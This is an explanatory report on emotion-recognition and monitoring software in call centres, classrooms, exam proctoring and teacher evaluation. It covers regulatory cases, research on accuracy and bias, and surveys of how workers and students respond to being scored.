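The bank hadn't told customers about any of this or given them a way to object. It said explaining would have made the introduction to each call too long. In its own risk assessment, the bank had classed the analysis as high-risk but offered no real remedies. The authority also found that the software was poor at predicting customers' emotions, according to DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case*. This counted against the bank legally, because it could hardly justify intruding on people's rights with a tool that didn't work.

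On 8 February 2022 the authority fined the bank 250 million forints, or about €650,000. It ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions and to make the rest of the processing comply with data protection law. CMS still lists the fine as Hungary's highest under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law.

The authority also objected that the bank had analysed employees' voices to measure their performance without safeguards. It told the bank to inform employees and to process no more of their data than it needed. It did not rule that all AI analysis of customer calls was illegal. The EU's separate ban on inferring emotions at work did not come until 2025.

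The authority also decided that the bank had used automated decision-making, because the software's list influenced which customers employees chose to call. Lewis Silkin's lawyers doubted this reading, since the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. But the authority's reading makes practical sense, because an employee who starts with a ranked list is unlikely to find an unhappy customer whom the software has placed at the bottom.

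### Pay and human review in British call centres

The most detailed recent account of how such scores affect workers is a British study, Pannini and Benassi's *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (2026). It draws on a November 2025 survey of more than 700 workers and interviews with union representatives from eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3 per cent of agents had their voices recorded constantly. This recording "typically" included sentiment analysis, so the share of agents whose calls were scored for sentiment was probably somewhat lower.

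Employers presented the software as more consistent and objective than supervisors who heard only a sample of calls. Pannini and Benassi accept that analysing every call makes it easier to spot recurring problems and training needs. But some workers reported that their performance scores dropped after the software was introduced and that nobody explained why.

Developers and managers usually assured union representatives that the software analysed only the technical content of a conversation. Many representatives were not convinced. They suspected that it also scored tone and might penalise some accents or put neurodiverse staff at a disadvantage. Pannini and Benassi report these as concerns and did not test the software. The workers couldn't test it either, because they didn't know the criteria. Many managers also seemed to have a limited understanding of how the software produced the scores.

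According to the union representatives, measures related to sentiment can change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40 per cent. This figure comes from the interviews, not from the survey of 700 workers. An agent who can earn £3,000 a year in bonuses could lose up to £1,200 of that.

In some call centres, agents could ask a manager to check a call that the software had scored badly, but in others this was hard to arrange. Workers appeared less negative about sentiment analysis where they could challenge scores more easily and managers could correct mistakes. Pannini and Benassi consider managers' power to correct the AI a key influence on whether workers see evaluation and pay as fair.

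That finding is about how workers felt and doesn't show that the corrected scores were accurate. Workplaces with good review procedures may also be better run in other ways. Reviewing single calls works well for obvious mistakes, such as the shared laugh that Cogito misread. It will hardly ever catch a 3-point accent penalty, because a manager who listens to a call scored 74 instead of 77 won't notice the error. An employer can find that kind of error only by comparing many calls from many agents.

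Besides criticising the software's accuracy, the representatives complained that employers had often consulted them only after deciding to adopt it, when they could do little about how it would affect pay or discipline.

Many workers may not know enough to challenge how they are scored. CWU's *T&FS*, a Communication Workers Union page, reports a 2024 survey of the union's members in telecoms and financial services. Of those surveyed, 87 per cent did not know what data their employers collected about them, and 95 per cent had never tried to find out how a particular technology worked. The questions covered workplace technology in general, so the figures don't show how many knew about sentiment analysis.

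### Does it improve service, and at what cost to staff?

Sellers and buyers of these systems report good results. MetLife's managers told Time that Cogito had raised customer satisfaction by 13 per cent and the share of problems solved in the first call by 3.5 per cent. Cogito's marketing page, *AI Makes Your Call Centers Brand Differentiators*, gives the first-call gain as 5 per cent for "insurers such as MetLife". Verint reports that a health insurer's net promoter score, a measure of how willing customers are to recommend a company, rose 16 per cent.

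These are before-and-after figures at best. Call centres often train their staff when they introduce new software, and without a comparison group nobody can tell which helped. Cogito also gives advice on pace, silences and interruptions, not only empathy. If customers were happier at MetLife, agents may simply have stopped talking over them, and software can detect interruptions without estimating anybody's feelings.

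Better-designed studies of AI tools that help or advise workers give some idea of what to expect. *AI and jobs* (2025), a research review, describes a field study of an AI assistant that worked with customer-support agents during conversations. Productivity rose by 15 per cent on average and by up to 30 per cent among less experienced agents, and customers' sentiment improved. Agents who more often followed the assistant's suggestions learned faster, even when the tool was unavailable. The assistant helped agents do their work, so the study doesn't show that scoring them on empathy would also improve it.

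The review also covers a telemarketing experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 sales agents who worked with or without an AI chatbot. The stronger agents felt more motivated and satisfied, but the weaker ones reported stress and lower morale, a difference that a call centre could miss if it looked only at average morale.

An experiment on performance feedback comes closer to call scoring. Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, studied 265 employees of a large financial services company. The company randomly assigned each employee to get feedback from AI or from a human manager. Separately, it randomly chose whether to tell each employee that the feedback came from AI or from a manager, regardless of the true source. The researchers could therefore separate the effect of the feedback itself from the effect of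 believing that a machine had produced it.

Employees who got the AI's feedback performed 12.9 per cent better than those who got feedback from a manager. The AI had found more mistakes and made more suggestions for correcting each one. But employees who were told their feedback came from AI performed 5.4 per cent worse than those who thought it came from a manager. They trusted the feedback less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI. The drop was smaller among people who had been with the company longer.

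If the two effects multiply, an employer that uses AI feedback openly still gains about 7 per cent (1.129 × 0.946 ≈ 1.07). It would gain more by hiding the AI, which gives employers a financial reason for secrecy. Tong and colleagues instead recommend explaining the system's purpose and scope to staff. Their results concern feedback on well-structured tasks, where a mistake is fairly easy to identify. The AI's advantage might not carry over to judging whether an agent was warm enough to a grieving caller, which is a much less structured task.

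Agents may also ignore the emotion readings. *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025) studied 13 agents at one call centre whose AI assistant included an emotion classifier, and found that they largely ignored the classifier. The study relied on the agents' own accounts, not usage logs, and 13 people at a single site can't represent a whole industry. Still, the finding is plausible, because agents can already hear when a customer is shouting.

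Most of the evidence on stress is about AI at work in general. A South Korean trade union federation surveyed 168 call-centre workers in late 2025, and 60.8 per cent said conditions had got worse after AI was introduced, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea study finds AI introduction has worsening conditions* (2026). The average number of daily complaints rose from 8.55 to 10.08, and many were about the AI systems themselves. Pannini and Benassi do look at sentiment analysis specifically, and call it a considerable source of stress, particularly because it affects pay.

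Tech Brew concluded in 2026 that AI monitoring was spreading before there was strong evidence that it improves work. A large call centre could produce such evidence fairly cheaply by giving every team the same coaching, introducing emotion scores to some teams before others in random order, and comparing repeat calls, sick leave and resignations between teams with and without the scores.

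## What has been tried in classrooms and online exams?

Schools and universities now use software to score students' faces and posture during lessons, flag suspicious behaviour in remote exams, and rate teaching staff. Until recently, only the teacher was likely to notice if a pupil looked uninterested, and pupils, unlike call-centre agents, are not paid to appear a certain way.

Schools and universities have real problems to solve. A lecturer facing 150 students can't see who got lost ten minutes in, and a teacher on a video call may see very little of anyone. A pupil who falls behind in October may get no help until a bad exam result in January. A university that can't supervise students at home has to bring them all to campus, trust them, or cancel the exam.

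### Cameras above the blackboard

Hangzhou No. 11, a secondary school in eastern China, began using the best-known classroom system in spring 2018. Hikvision, the world's largest maker of video surveillance equipment, supplied it. According to the trade site ID Tech Wire, three cameras above the blackboard filmed the class, and the software took attendance and notified the teacher about whether individual students were paying attention.

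Accounts differ on what the software read from pupils' faces. The South China Morning Post reported that it classed pupils as happy, bored or focused and used this to record how much they had enjoyed the lesson. ID Tech Wire reported that it classed them as happy, sad, angry, surprised or neutral, and inferred their attention from those labels. If the second account is right, somebody had to decide which labels counted as paying attention. A pupil stuck on a geometry problem may well look neutral or angry while concentrating hard.

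The school called the camera "an insightful eye" and said it would also supervise teachers to improve their technique. It had not asked pupils or parents for consent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *At this Chinese school, Big Brother was watching students*, and Chinese educators criticised it for rushing ahead with an unproven system. The cameras were still in use a year later, in April 2019, according to Caixin Global's *Pilot Programs Are Spying on Kids in the Classroom*, which reported that the pupils knew exactly what the cameras could do.

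Pupils at another Chinese school did not know that it had a similar system, from the company Hanwang. Sixth Tone's *Camera Above the Classroom* recounts how one of them, Jason Todd, found out in September 2018 from a trending hashtag on the social network Weibo, #ThankGodIGraduatedAlready. Someone had posted a photograph of a classroom seen from above. When Jason told some of his classmates, one boy said he wanted to smash the camera, and another shushed him in case it was recording.

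### Watching pupils study at home

During the pandemic, the Hong Kong start-up Find Solution AI sold schools a system for pupils working at home. CNN (2021) reported on its use at True Light College, where pupils did homework and tests on a platform called 4 Little Trees. The software tracked points on their faces through the camera and estimated their emotions as they worked. Ka Tim Chu, a teacher and vice principal, had looked at pupils' faces to see how they were coping with classwork, and now used the software to do the same online.

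The founder, Viola Lam, argued that this could make a virtual classroom as good as a real one, or better. She told CNN that pupils who used the platform did about 10 per cent better in exams, and that the number of Hong Kong schools using it had grown from 34 to 83 in a year. The exam figure doesn't show that reading faces helped, because pupils on the platform were also doing exercises, getting marks and receiving a teacher's attention, any of which could raise their results.

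The question of how much facial analysis adds, which HireVue answered by dropping it, also applies to 4 Little Trees, because the platform already has the pupils' answers. If a girl gets four fractions questions wrong in a row, her teacher knows she needs help with fractions, whatever her expression. Emotion scores would be useful only if they identified pupils who needed help and whose answers didn't show it, such as someone getting everything right but close to giving up. A school could test this by giving some teachers the marks and the emotion scores and others only the marks, then comparing how early each group helped the pupils who later struggled.

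The chip maker Intel worked on a similar problem with Classroom Technologies, whose virtual-classroom software, Class, runs on top of Zoom. Kate Kaye described the project for the news site Protocol in *Intel thinks its AI knows what students think and feel in class* (2022). Intel's system was meant to use students' facial expressions and their interactions with the lesson material to detect whether they were bored, distracted or confused. The two companies were testing it as a research project, and schools could not buy it.

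Using the lesson material as well as faces is better than using faces alone, because a frown during a video means something different from a frown at a login screen. But Intel's researchers trained their models on labels from people with a background in psychology who watched recordings of students, so the models learned to identify students who look confused. A two-minute quiz would also find students who are confused but don't look it, and those who don't realise they have misunderstood.

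### Nanjing University's "heads-up rate"

The largest recent dispute was over a much simpler measurement, the number of students with their heads raised. In the autumn of 2026, students at Nanjing University, one of China's leading universities, learned that a "smart classroom system" would count this. The contract was worth more than 31 million yuan and covered 113 teaching rooms on one campus.

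China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026) reproduces a screenshot of the system's output that spread online. For one lecture, the system counted 95 of an expected 159 students, or just under 60 per cent, and marked 70 as late. It put the heads-up rate at 92.63 per cent.

The last figure works out at 88 of the 95 students present. The heads-up rate leaves out the 64 students who hadn't come, so it can be higher when bored students stay away. If all 64 had turned up and half of them had spent the lecture on their phones, the rate would have dropped to 120 out of 159, or 75 per cent, even though 32 more people were looking up.

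The number of late students also looks odd. Either nearly three-quarters of those present came late, or the system had the wrong start time or counted some people twice. A lecturer who was in the room would know which explanation was right, but an administrator comparing 113 rooms would not.

Even when the count is right, a raised head is weak evidence of attention. The blogger Ye Kefei, whom China Digital Times translates, points out that one student may be bent over a textbook while another looks up with his mind wandering. Many students in the screenshot had computers in front of them, and anyone taking notes has to look down.

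The threat to their marks probably angered students most. Shen Bin (沈彬, 2026) reports in *一流学府何必强求抬头率？* that a teacher told a class group chat that the attendance data would directly affect students' coursework marks, and that in serious cases students could lose the right to sit the exam. The university denied this on 4 November. It said it had stopped counting raised heads and would only pilot the attendance count that term, to support improvements in teaching. It also denied collecting or recognising students' faces.

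The denial is hard to reconcile with the project's specification. A camera that only counts heads can show that 64 people are missing but not which 64, so docking an individual's marks would require a system that identifies people. Jimu News (极目新闻) pointed out in *南大启用智慧教室引争议，使用边界到底在哪里* (2026) that the tender documents asked for "face recognition". China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), in *只有聊到交友、恋爱的话题，学生才会抬起头* (2026), adds that the planned functions included an automatic roll call. The university may have bought these functions and left them switched off, but students can't verify that from their seats, and the university could switch them on later without installing new cameras.

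Nanjing retreated quickly but only partly, and other universities have not followed. China Newsweek found that several, including Jiangnan University and Shenyang Institute of Technology, already used AI systems to inspect teaching. Many universities routinely track "three rates": attendance, raised heads and seats filled at the front. Some add a fourth for interaction. In the European Union, by contrast, *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives "an AI system that monitors the attention of students and/or teachers" as an example of a banned practice.

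One detail in the Chinese coverage supports the universities' case. Liu Han, a philosophy lecturer, told China Newsweek that students kept playing games even when he walked down and stood next to them. That is a serious problem, but he could already see it without a camera.

### How proctoring software produces a flag

Most proctoring software infers an intent to cheat from signs that anxiety or a disability can also produce. Although it resembles these classroom systems, its vendors don't claim that it reads emotion.

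Products differ, but before a typical exam the student installs a browser extension or a special browser, which may block other tabs and programs. They hold an identity card up to the webcam and may have to film the room, including the desk. Once the exam starts, the software collects several streams of data at once.

The simplest exam-monitoring method is face detection, which checks every few moments whether a face is in the picture. If there is no face, the student may have left, and if there are two, someone may be helping. The software tracks head movement by locating landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose, then using their positions to work out which way the head is turned. Some products also estimate gaze from the position of the pupils, which is harder with an ordinary webcam. The microphone picks up noise above a set level, and the browser logs keystrokes,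 copying and pasting, and attempts to open another window.

The software next compares each stream with a threshold. An instructor might set it to flag anyone who looks away from the screen for more than a few seconds, or turn that check off. Finally, the software combines the flags into a suspicion score or a priority for review, and gives the instructor a list of students with the most suspicious at the top and the relevant moments marked on each recording.

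Some software uses relative thresholds, flagging students who behave unusually compared with their classmates. Suppose students look away from the screen for an average of 60 seconds during an exam, with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, and the software flags anyone more than two standard deviations above the average. If the times follow a bell curve, it will flag about 2.3 per cent of students, or nine in a class of 400, even if nobody cheats. If half the class looks away to read notes taped to the wall, the threshold rises and the software flags fewer of the cheats.

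A student with a tic disorder may turn their head dozens of times during an exam. Someone with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder may look around the room to think, and a blind student may not face the screen at all. Others read questions aloud to understand them, or have a toddler next door. An instructor who knows this can adjust the settings, but students then have to disclose a disability before the exam, or explain it afterwards to someone who already has them listed as suspected cheaters.

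Suppliers generally reply that the software only flags and a person decides. The reviewer helps in clear cases, such as when a second face belongs to a cat or a poster. But if the recording shows a student glancing to the left for four seconds, the reviewer can't see what was there, so watching the clip again adds almost no information.

### Does it catch people who cheat?

*On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. Thirty computer science students took a test under Proctorio, one of the most widely used proctoring products. The researchers had asked six of them to cheat in various ways and another five to act nervously while working honestly.

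Proctorio flagged none of the six cheats. A person who checked independently caught one.

The researchers concluded that the software's sensitivity, meaning the share of cheats it detects, was very close to zero. That conclusion is a little stronger than a test with six cheats can support. If Proctorio caught 39 per cent of cheats, it would still miss six in a row about one time in twenty. The experiment therefore shows that Proctorio is very unlikely to be good at detecting cheats, but it could still be mediocre. The researchers also acknowledged that the volunteers knew far more about computers than most students, who might cheat in ways that are easier to catch.

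Most of the participants nevertheless thought that proctoring would deter people from cheating. Bergmans and colleagues compared it to a placebo, which has some effect because people believe in it. Deterrence is a reason to use the software, since a university would rather prevent cheating than punish it. But this argument relies on students' fear of the camera, and would apply equally to a camera connected to nothing. The software also puts honest students at risk of being flagged.

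The participants' opinions don't show how large the deterrent effect is. To measure it, a university could randomly assign students to take a low-stakes online test with or without proctoring, then give everyone a similar test in a supervised room. If scores fell much more on the second test for the unproctored students than for the proctored ones, proctoring had probably prevented some cheating.

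### Whom does it flag?

In *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues (2022) examined the software's output from real exams taken by 357 students on four university courses in the United States. They compared how strongly it recommended that an instructor review each student for possible cheating.

The software was significantly more likely to give Black students and students with darker skin a high priority for review. It flagged men and women at similar rates overall, but it flagged women with the darkest skin far more often than it flagged darker-skinned men or lighter-skinned students of either sex. A university that had checked only for a difference between men and women would have missed this disparity.

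The study did not establish who had cheated, so it can't give a false-alarm rate for each group. But differences in cheating seem unlikely to explain the pattern. A more ordinary explanation is that face detection may fail more often on dark skin, particularly in poor light. The software would then record more moments with "no face", and these failures would appear in the log as something the student did.

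The results come from one product at one university, and suppliers can improve face detection. A university buying a product now should ask for that product's figures for each combination of skin tone and sex, with enough students in each group for a meaningful comparison.

### Two students who complained

Robin Pocornie, a Black student of bioinformatics at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) in Amsterdam, took exams under Proctorio during the pandemic. The software had trouble finding her face, so she shone a lamp on it while she worked. She took her case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an official body that gives non-binding rulings on discrimination.

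In December 2022 the Institute issued an interim ruling in her favour, finding enough evidence to presume that the software had discriminated against her. She had no access to the program and could not have proved how it worked, but under equal-treatment law the presumption meant that the university had to prove there had been no discrimination.

The university then produced data on her exams and other students', and in October 2023 the Institute decided that the university had rebutted the presumption. The evidence did not show that she had been worse off than others because of her skin colour. However, the Institute ruled that the VU had not handled her complaint with enough care, and that this was itself discrimination.

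The case shows how much depends on who has to produce the logs. If the burden of proof had stayed with Pocornie, nobody would have had to look at them. The case does not establish that Proctorio discriminated against Pocornie, although people often cite it that way. It also does not show that the software works equally well on everyone, because the Institute was deciding about one student's exams.

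The American case was about a room scan. In February 2021, Aaron Ogletree was about to take a remote chemistry test at Cleveland State University, a public university in Ohio, when a proctor asked him to show his bedroom on camera. He had confidential papers lying there and no time to put them away, but he complied and later sued.

In *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), a federal district court ruled that the scan was a search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars unreasonable searches by the government, and that it was unreasonable. The scan was short, and the university argued that it was a routine way to protect the exam. The judge gave more weight to the privacy of the home, and noted that the university used scans inconsistently and had other ways to discourage cheating.

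The ruling does not apply to private universities, because the Fourth Amendment binds only public ones. The case was about filming a bedroom, so the court did not decide whether software may track a student's eyes. It also made no difference to Ogletree whether the scan could detect cheating, because even a perfectly accurate scan would have shown his papers.

Both students were in their own homes because their universities had moved exams online. Online exams benefit students who are ill, care for relatives, or live hours from campus, and these students would lose out if universities dropped proctoring and offered only exam halls. But universities have other options, such as open-book questions, coursework, or a five-minute conversation in which the student explains two of their answers. Holding these conversations with 400 students takes a lot of staff time, though much less if the instructor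 talks only to a random sample.

### Scoring the teachers

Data about a class can easily be used to judge its teacher. China Digital Times reported that Nanjing's system could track whether instructors were standing, sitting or walking around, and flag "sensitive words" in discussions. At Wuhan University's School of Urban Design, attendance and raised heads count for 30 per cent of the overall rating of a course's teaching. China Newsweek cites this as an example of inspection by people, so the incentive exists even without software. Teachers who rank in the university's bottom ten twice in a row are not allowed to lead a course the following term.

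Zhou Jin, an economics lecturer in Henan province, described a milder version to the magazine. His college posts low heads-up rates in a staff group chat, which embarrasses people but doesn't affect awards. The rate falls if lecturers there and elsewhere let students use their phones, but students may give them worse ratings if they crack down. The measure is unfair in the same way as marking call-centre agents on a caller's mood, because someone teaching compulsory statistics at eight in the morning will look worse than someone teaching an elective after lunch.

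Multiverse, a British company that trains apprentices, uses software called Compass to analyse online lessons and rate instructors on their speech. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Is Now Rating Teachers at a UK Firm on Filler Words* (2026), instructors say that it flags pauses, filler words and supposed digressions, and that the constant analysis has made them anxious. One description was "horrendous stress". The company says Compass gives advice for professional development and does not make employment decisions.

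None of the three things Compass flags is an emotion, and they differ in how much judgement they need. Counting "um" is easy, but deciding that somebody has digressed requires a view of what the lesson was for. If an apprentice mentions a spreadsheet that keeps breaking at work and the instructor spends three minutes on it, that could be a digression or the most useful part of the hour.

Pauses are worse still, because good teachers pause on purpose. In the 1970s the American researcher Mary Budd Rowe found that teachers typically waited only about a second after asking a question, and that pupils gave longer and better answers when teachers waited three seconds or more. Software that treats silence as a fault would encourage instructors to wait less, unless it can distinguish a pause after a question from one spent looking for a slide.

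The company's defence may be true and still not reassure its staff. Multiverse says on its blog that it hires, trains and evaluates every coach against its "Compass Framework". That passage describes a set of standards and doesn't mention the lesson software. But if the software's advice follows the same standards and managers can see it, they will find it hard to ignore when they evaluate someone. Multiverse could settle the matter by letting only the instructor see the results, and it would lose little by doing so if the purpose is development.

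*A Homegrown AI Coach Critiques Teachers on Their Lessons* (Klein, 2026) describes LessonLens, a tool from the Peninsula school district near Seattle. James Cantonwine, who runs research and assessment there, built it because teachers in the district's smallest schools, with 250 pupils or fewer, didn't get the personal coaching available at larger ones. Teachers upload recordings of their own lessons and receive a critique, and they can choose not to upload a lesson that went badly.

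There is decent evidence that feedback of this kind can change how people teach. Demszky, Liu and colleagues tested a tool called M-Powering Teachers in a randomised trial with 1,136 instructors on a large online programming course. The tool pointed out moments when instructors had built on something a student said, and instructors who received this feedback did so 13 per cent more. The researchers measured the improvement with language software, so part of it could reflect instructors learning which phrases the software detects. The instructors were also volunteers teaching small groups online, so the result may not apply to schoolteachers with a class of thirty.

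Dora Demszky, who led that work, told Education Week (2023) that the tool makes mistakes and that "we wouldn't want it to be used in any high-stakes decisionmaking". General chatbots have additional weaknesses. The University of Maryland, reviewing early studies of AI coaching, warns that ChatGPT can give very different answers to the same prompt about the same transcript, and tends to produce answers that users want to hear. A teacher who gets odd advice can run the lesson through again or ignore it. If a head teacher received the same output as a rating, the result could depend on which run the head saw.

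## How do people respond when their emotions are scored?

People who know that software scores their emotions mostly say they adjust to it by controlling their faces and voices and being careful about where they complain. But researchers have interviewed few such people, and most of the evidence comes from people imagining a system they have never knowingly worked under.

### Six workers who knew

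Roemmich and colleagues interviewed 15 American workers in 2021, for about 90 minutes each. Six said their employers used software to infer how they felt: three customer service representatives, a teacher, a healthcare aide and a research associate. The interviewer asked the other nine to imagine such software, for example by supposing that any security cameras at their workplace could detect emotions. The researchers avoided words such as "AI" and "surveillance" until the interviewee used them. They relied on the six workers' descriptions of the software and did not examine it themselves.

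The nine who were imagining such software made the firmest statements of principle about privacy. "Don't worry about how I feel, just let me do my job," one man said. A teacher objected even to software reporting that she was happy. A social worker accepted staff surveys because she could choose her answers, but she didn't want software working out her feelings from her writing or her body's reactions. More accurate software would not resolve these objections and might strengthen them.

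The workers with experience treated privacy as more of a practical task. The teacher among them taught online while software analysed her face and voice as part of her performance metrics. She disagreed with an automated lesson plan and didn't want her employer to know, so she lowered her voice and tightly controlled her expression. Acting cheerful hid what she thought and also met the demands of the job. She said teachers who didn't express themselves "the right way" got coaching and a warning that they might not be rehired.

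Eventually she felt she wasn't allowed to have any negative emotions at work, even when teenagers told her she looked fat. She expected an investigation if she "did get a little heated one day".

One of the customer service representatives got a prompt whenever the software rated her as not cheerful enough: "Hey, we need you to smile more, you got this!" She had to stay upbeat even with customers who were openly racist or who refused her help when they saw that she was Black. The healthcare aide, also a Black woman, described similar encounters with patients. Both found some meaning in staying calm, and the representative hoped that excellent service might change a racist customer's mind. Still, requiring the same cheerfulness on every call is much harder on these two women than on colleagues whose customers are polite.

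Another representative worked in a call centre that analysed webcam video. His employer asked staff to sign a consent form, and he said they had to sign if they wanted to keep their jobs. He also said a colleague's performance review drew partly on the camera data, which suggested that the colleague was dissatisfied. Managers then began to doubt whether the colleague was "up to the role". Staff complained about the system only in person, where it couldn't record them.

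The most serious story concerns a colleague of the healthcare aide. When her employer brought up her negative emotions and lack of warmth with patients, she felt forced to reveal that she was pregnant. The employer told her to improve or quit, and she eventually left. The account is second-hand and doesn't include the employer's side. If it is right, the software may well have read her mood correctly, and that reading led her to disclose medical information she had wanted to keep private.

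Six people can show that these things happen, but not how often. Most of the six had jobs that already required a pleasant manner, so a warehouse worker or an accountant might react differently.

### What 395 people expected

In a larger study, *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023) asked people to imagine emotion analytics at work and analysed written answers from 395 American adults. Of these, 289 came from a sample balanced by age, sex and race. The researchers added 106 participants who were people of colour, were transgender or non-binary, or had experience of mental illness.

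Respondents first rated 28 short scenarios in which an employer inferred their emotions from speech and writing or from images. Each scenario gave a purpose that sounded useful, such as diagnosing mental illness earlier. They then described in their own words any benefits and risks to themselves.

| What respondents wrote about | Share |
|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 50.9% |
| Wrong readings that an employer might believe | 36% |
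| Unfair decisions about jobs, benefits or promotion | 33.4% |
| No benefit to themselves | 32% |
| More support for their health, or awareness of it | 30.6% |
| Earlier detection of a health condition | 15.9% |
| Bias by race, gender, disability or similar | 15.9% |
| Changing their behaviour to suit the system | 7.6% |
| Refusing to work under it | 3.5% |

One person could raise several of these points, and the percentages count only people who brought a point up themselves. More would probably have agreed with each concern if the researchers had asked about it directly. It is striking that 32 per cent saw no benefit, since they had just read 28 scenarios suggesting benefits.

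People with similar mental health experiences could be hopeful or afraid. One respondent thought software might spot a relapse of obsessive-compulsive disorder early enough for them to act on it. Another, with several health conditions, expected employers to use the same kind of information to fire people or deny them promotion. An app that reported only to its user could provide the early warning the first respondent hoped for without showing the employer anything.

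Respondents' fears about race concerned both the software and what managers would do with it. A disabled Black woman doubted that programmers would take race and culture into account. Another respondent expected employers to use the output as "evidence" to justify treating women and minorities unfairly. Removing bias from the software would help with the first problem, but it could make this misuse worse by giving the output more authority.

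In the study, people from marginalised groups made up 72 per cent of those who saw no benefit, but 83 per cent of those who hoped for more support. These figures don't show that marginalised people were more hostile to the technology. They may have both more to gain and more to lose, depending on how well their employer responds.

Some respondents expected to conform. One woman said she would "fake a smile" to keep her employer from knowing her mental state. A disabled respondent expected to put huge effort into masking (imitating the behaviour other people expect), even when alone in the office. This respondent thought the effort would leave them distracted and unproductive, and that the software might flag them anyway.

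Others said they would refuse by quitting, turning down a job or withholding consent, but only 14 people wrote this, and one of them, who vowed never to accept such a job, was already retired. Corvite and colleagues point out that many workers can't afford to quit. The evidence for refusal is almost all predictions. The closest to an actual case is a call-centre worker who left after the dispute over the consent form, according to the representative with the webcam. The evidence for conforming is better, because workers with experience described doing it.

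The ratings from this survey project appear in a separate paper, Roemmich and Andalibi's *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, which compared a representative sample of 300 people with 385 people from minority groups. People generally judged emotion inference unfavourably, but they were more positive about using it for workplace safety or to support the mental health of whole groups of staff than to diagnose individuals. All the scenarios assumed that the employer had consent and would keep the information confidential, so they describe a better employer than many workers have. Because the two papers draw on the same survey, their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

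### Public opinion

The best-known opinion figure comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults in December 2022. In *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers*, Rainie, Anderson and colleagues (2023) report that 70 per cent opposed employers using face recognition to analyse employees' facial expressions, and 9 per cent favoured it. The question didn't mention emotions or cover the analysis of voices or text, though people often cite the result as opposition to emotion analysis.

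In the same survey, more people favoured than opposed using face recognition to record attendance (45 to 35 per cent) and using AI to monitor how employees drive on work trips (43 to 34 per cent), so they weren't against all cameras or monitoring. They were almost evenly split on using AI to analyse how shop workers interact with customers (34 per cent in favour, 37 per cent against). This is close to what call-centre software does. A supplier that describes its product as analysing customer service will probably meet much less opposition than one that says it analyses faces.

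Most respondents (73 per cent) also expected face recognition to misinterpret expressions if employers used it at work. On AI monitoring in general, 81 per cent thought workers would feel inappropriately watched. That view was more common in high-income households (90 per cent) than in low-income ones (70 per cent). People in low-paid service jobs may be more likely to have a supervisor listening in, and perhaps those who are used to monitoring find it less remarkable.

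The University of Michigan's *Feeling unheard* (2025) reports a survey of nearly 600 people in the United States about emotion analytics. Comfort was low in all 11 settings, including workplaces, education, job interviews and even health care, the most acceptable setting. People were somewhat more comfortable with software detecting happiness or surprise than other emotions. People of colour were generally more comfortable than white people, except in a few settings such as public spaces and job interviews. These results are more mixed than the opening of the university's announcement, which describes minorities as less comfortable.

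Evidence from other countries is thinner. Corvite and colleagues cite British surveys that also found discomfort, and a study that found students had privacy concerns about emotion analytics in education. Roemmich and colleagues cite research by Mantello and colleagues, which found that job-seekers' attitudes were negative overall but varied with cultural background. An American survey is therefore a poor guide to how South Korean applicants feel about a scored interview.

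Many respondents may never have seen the technology in use. Most people don't know it exists, according to Georgia Tech (2025). Noura Howell, a researcher there, and two doctoral students held workshops in Atlanta where people could try it before giving their views. Trying it could make people more or less critical, depending on how well the software works during the demonstration.

### Do applicants think it is fair?

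The Michigan group has also studied job applicants. *U.S. Job-Seekers' Organizational Justice Perceptions of Emotion AI-Enabled Interviews* (Pyle, Roemmich and Andalibi, 2024) draws on organisational justice, a field that distinguishes fair outcomes from fair procedures and respectful treatment. An applicant can get the job and still think the procedure was unfair, for instance because nobody explained what the software assessed.

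Most experiments on fairness concern hiring algorithms in general, and their results conflict. In the four online studies in *Applicants’ Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures*, people playing applicants judged hiring by algorithm less fair than hiring by a person, whether or not an algorithm helped that person. But *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows*, from the University of Kansas, describes an experiment in which fairness ratings did not seem to depend on whether a manager, an algorithm or both had made the decision. Participants responded well when told that a human manager had made 1,000 decisions without bias.

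Babaee and Shank (2025) found in *Trust and Procedural Justice Mediate the Effects of AI Hiring* that people were less interested in applying to organisations that use AI in hiring. *Kick robots away with heart and head*, from Xi'an Jiaotong University in China, attributes a similar effect to negative emotions and reduced trust. The finding about trust is probably more reliable than the one about negative emotions, because the laboratory experiment used FaceReader, which is weak at recognising negative emotions in Eastern faces.

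Stated reluctance is a poor guide to how many people would actually not apply. In Pew's survey, 66 per cent of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. Yet HireVue had plenty of applicants to score, and people who need work may have little choice. The field experiment on technology jobs provides firmer evidence, because real applicants dropped out when faced with recorded interviews. But they were reacting to the whole format, not specifically to emotion scoring.

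### When people perform for the score

Once people know that a score matters, they may change the behaviour it is based on without feeling any differently. The score then increasingly measures behaviour they put on to influence it.

Suppose an employer wants to find unhappy staff and uses software that detects smiles perfectly. Of 100 workers, 50 are content and 50 are unhappy. Before anyone knows about the software, 30 of the content workers and 10 of the unhappy ones smile regularly. Then managers start speaking privately to people who don't smile, and half the non-smilers in each group begin to smile.

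| | Smiling before | Smiling after |
|---|---|---|
| Content workers (50) | 30 | 40 |
| Unhappy workers (50) | 10 | 30 |
| Share of smiling workers who are content | 75% | 57% |

The number of smiling workers has risen from 40 to 70, and the employer could report this as a great improvement in morale, although nobody is happier. The software used to pick out 40 of the 50 unhappy workers because they weren't smiling, and now it picks out only 20. It still detects every smile correctly, so testing how accurately it detects smiles would not reveal the problem.

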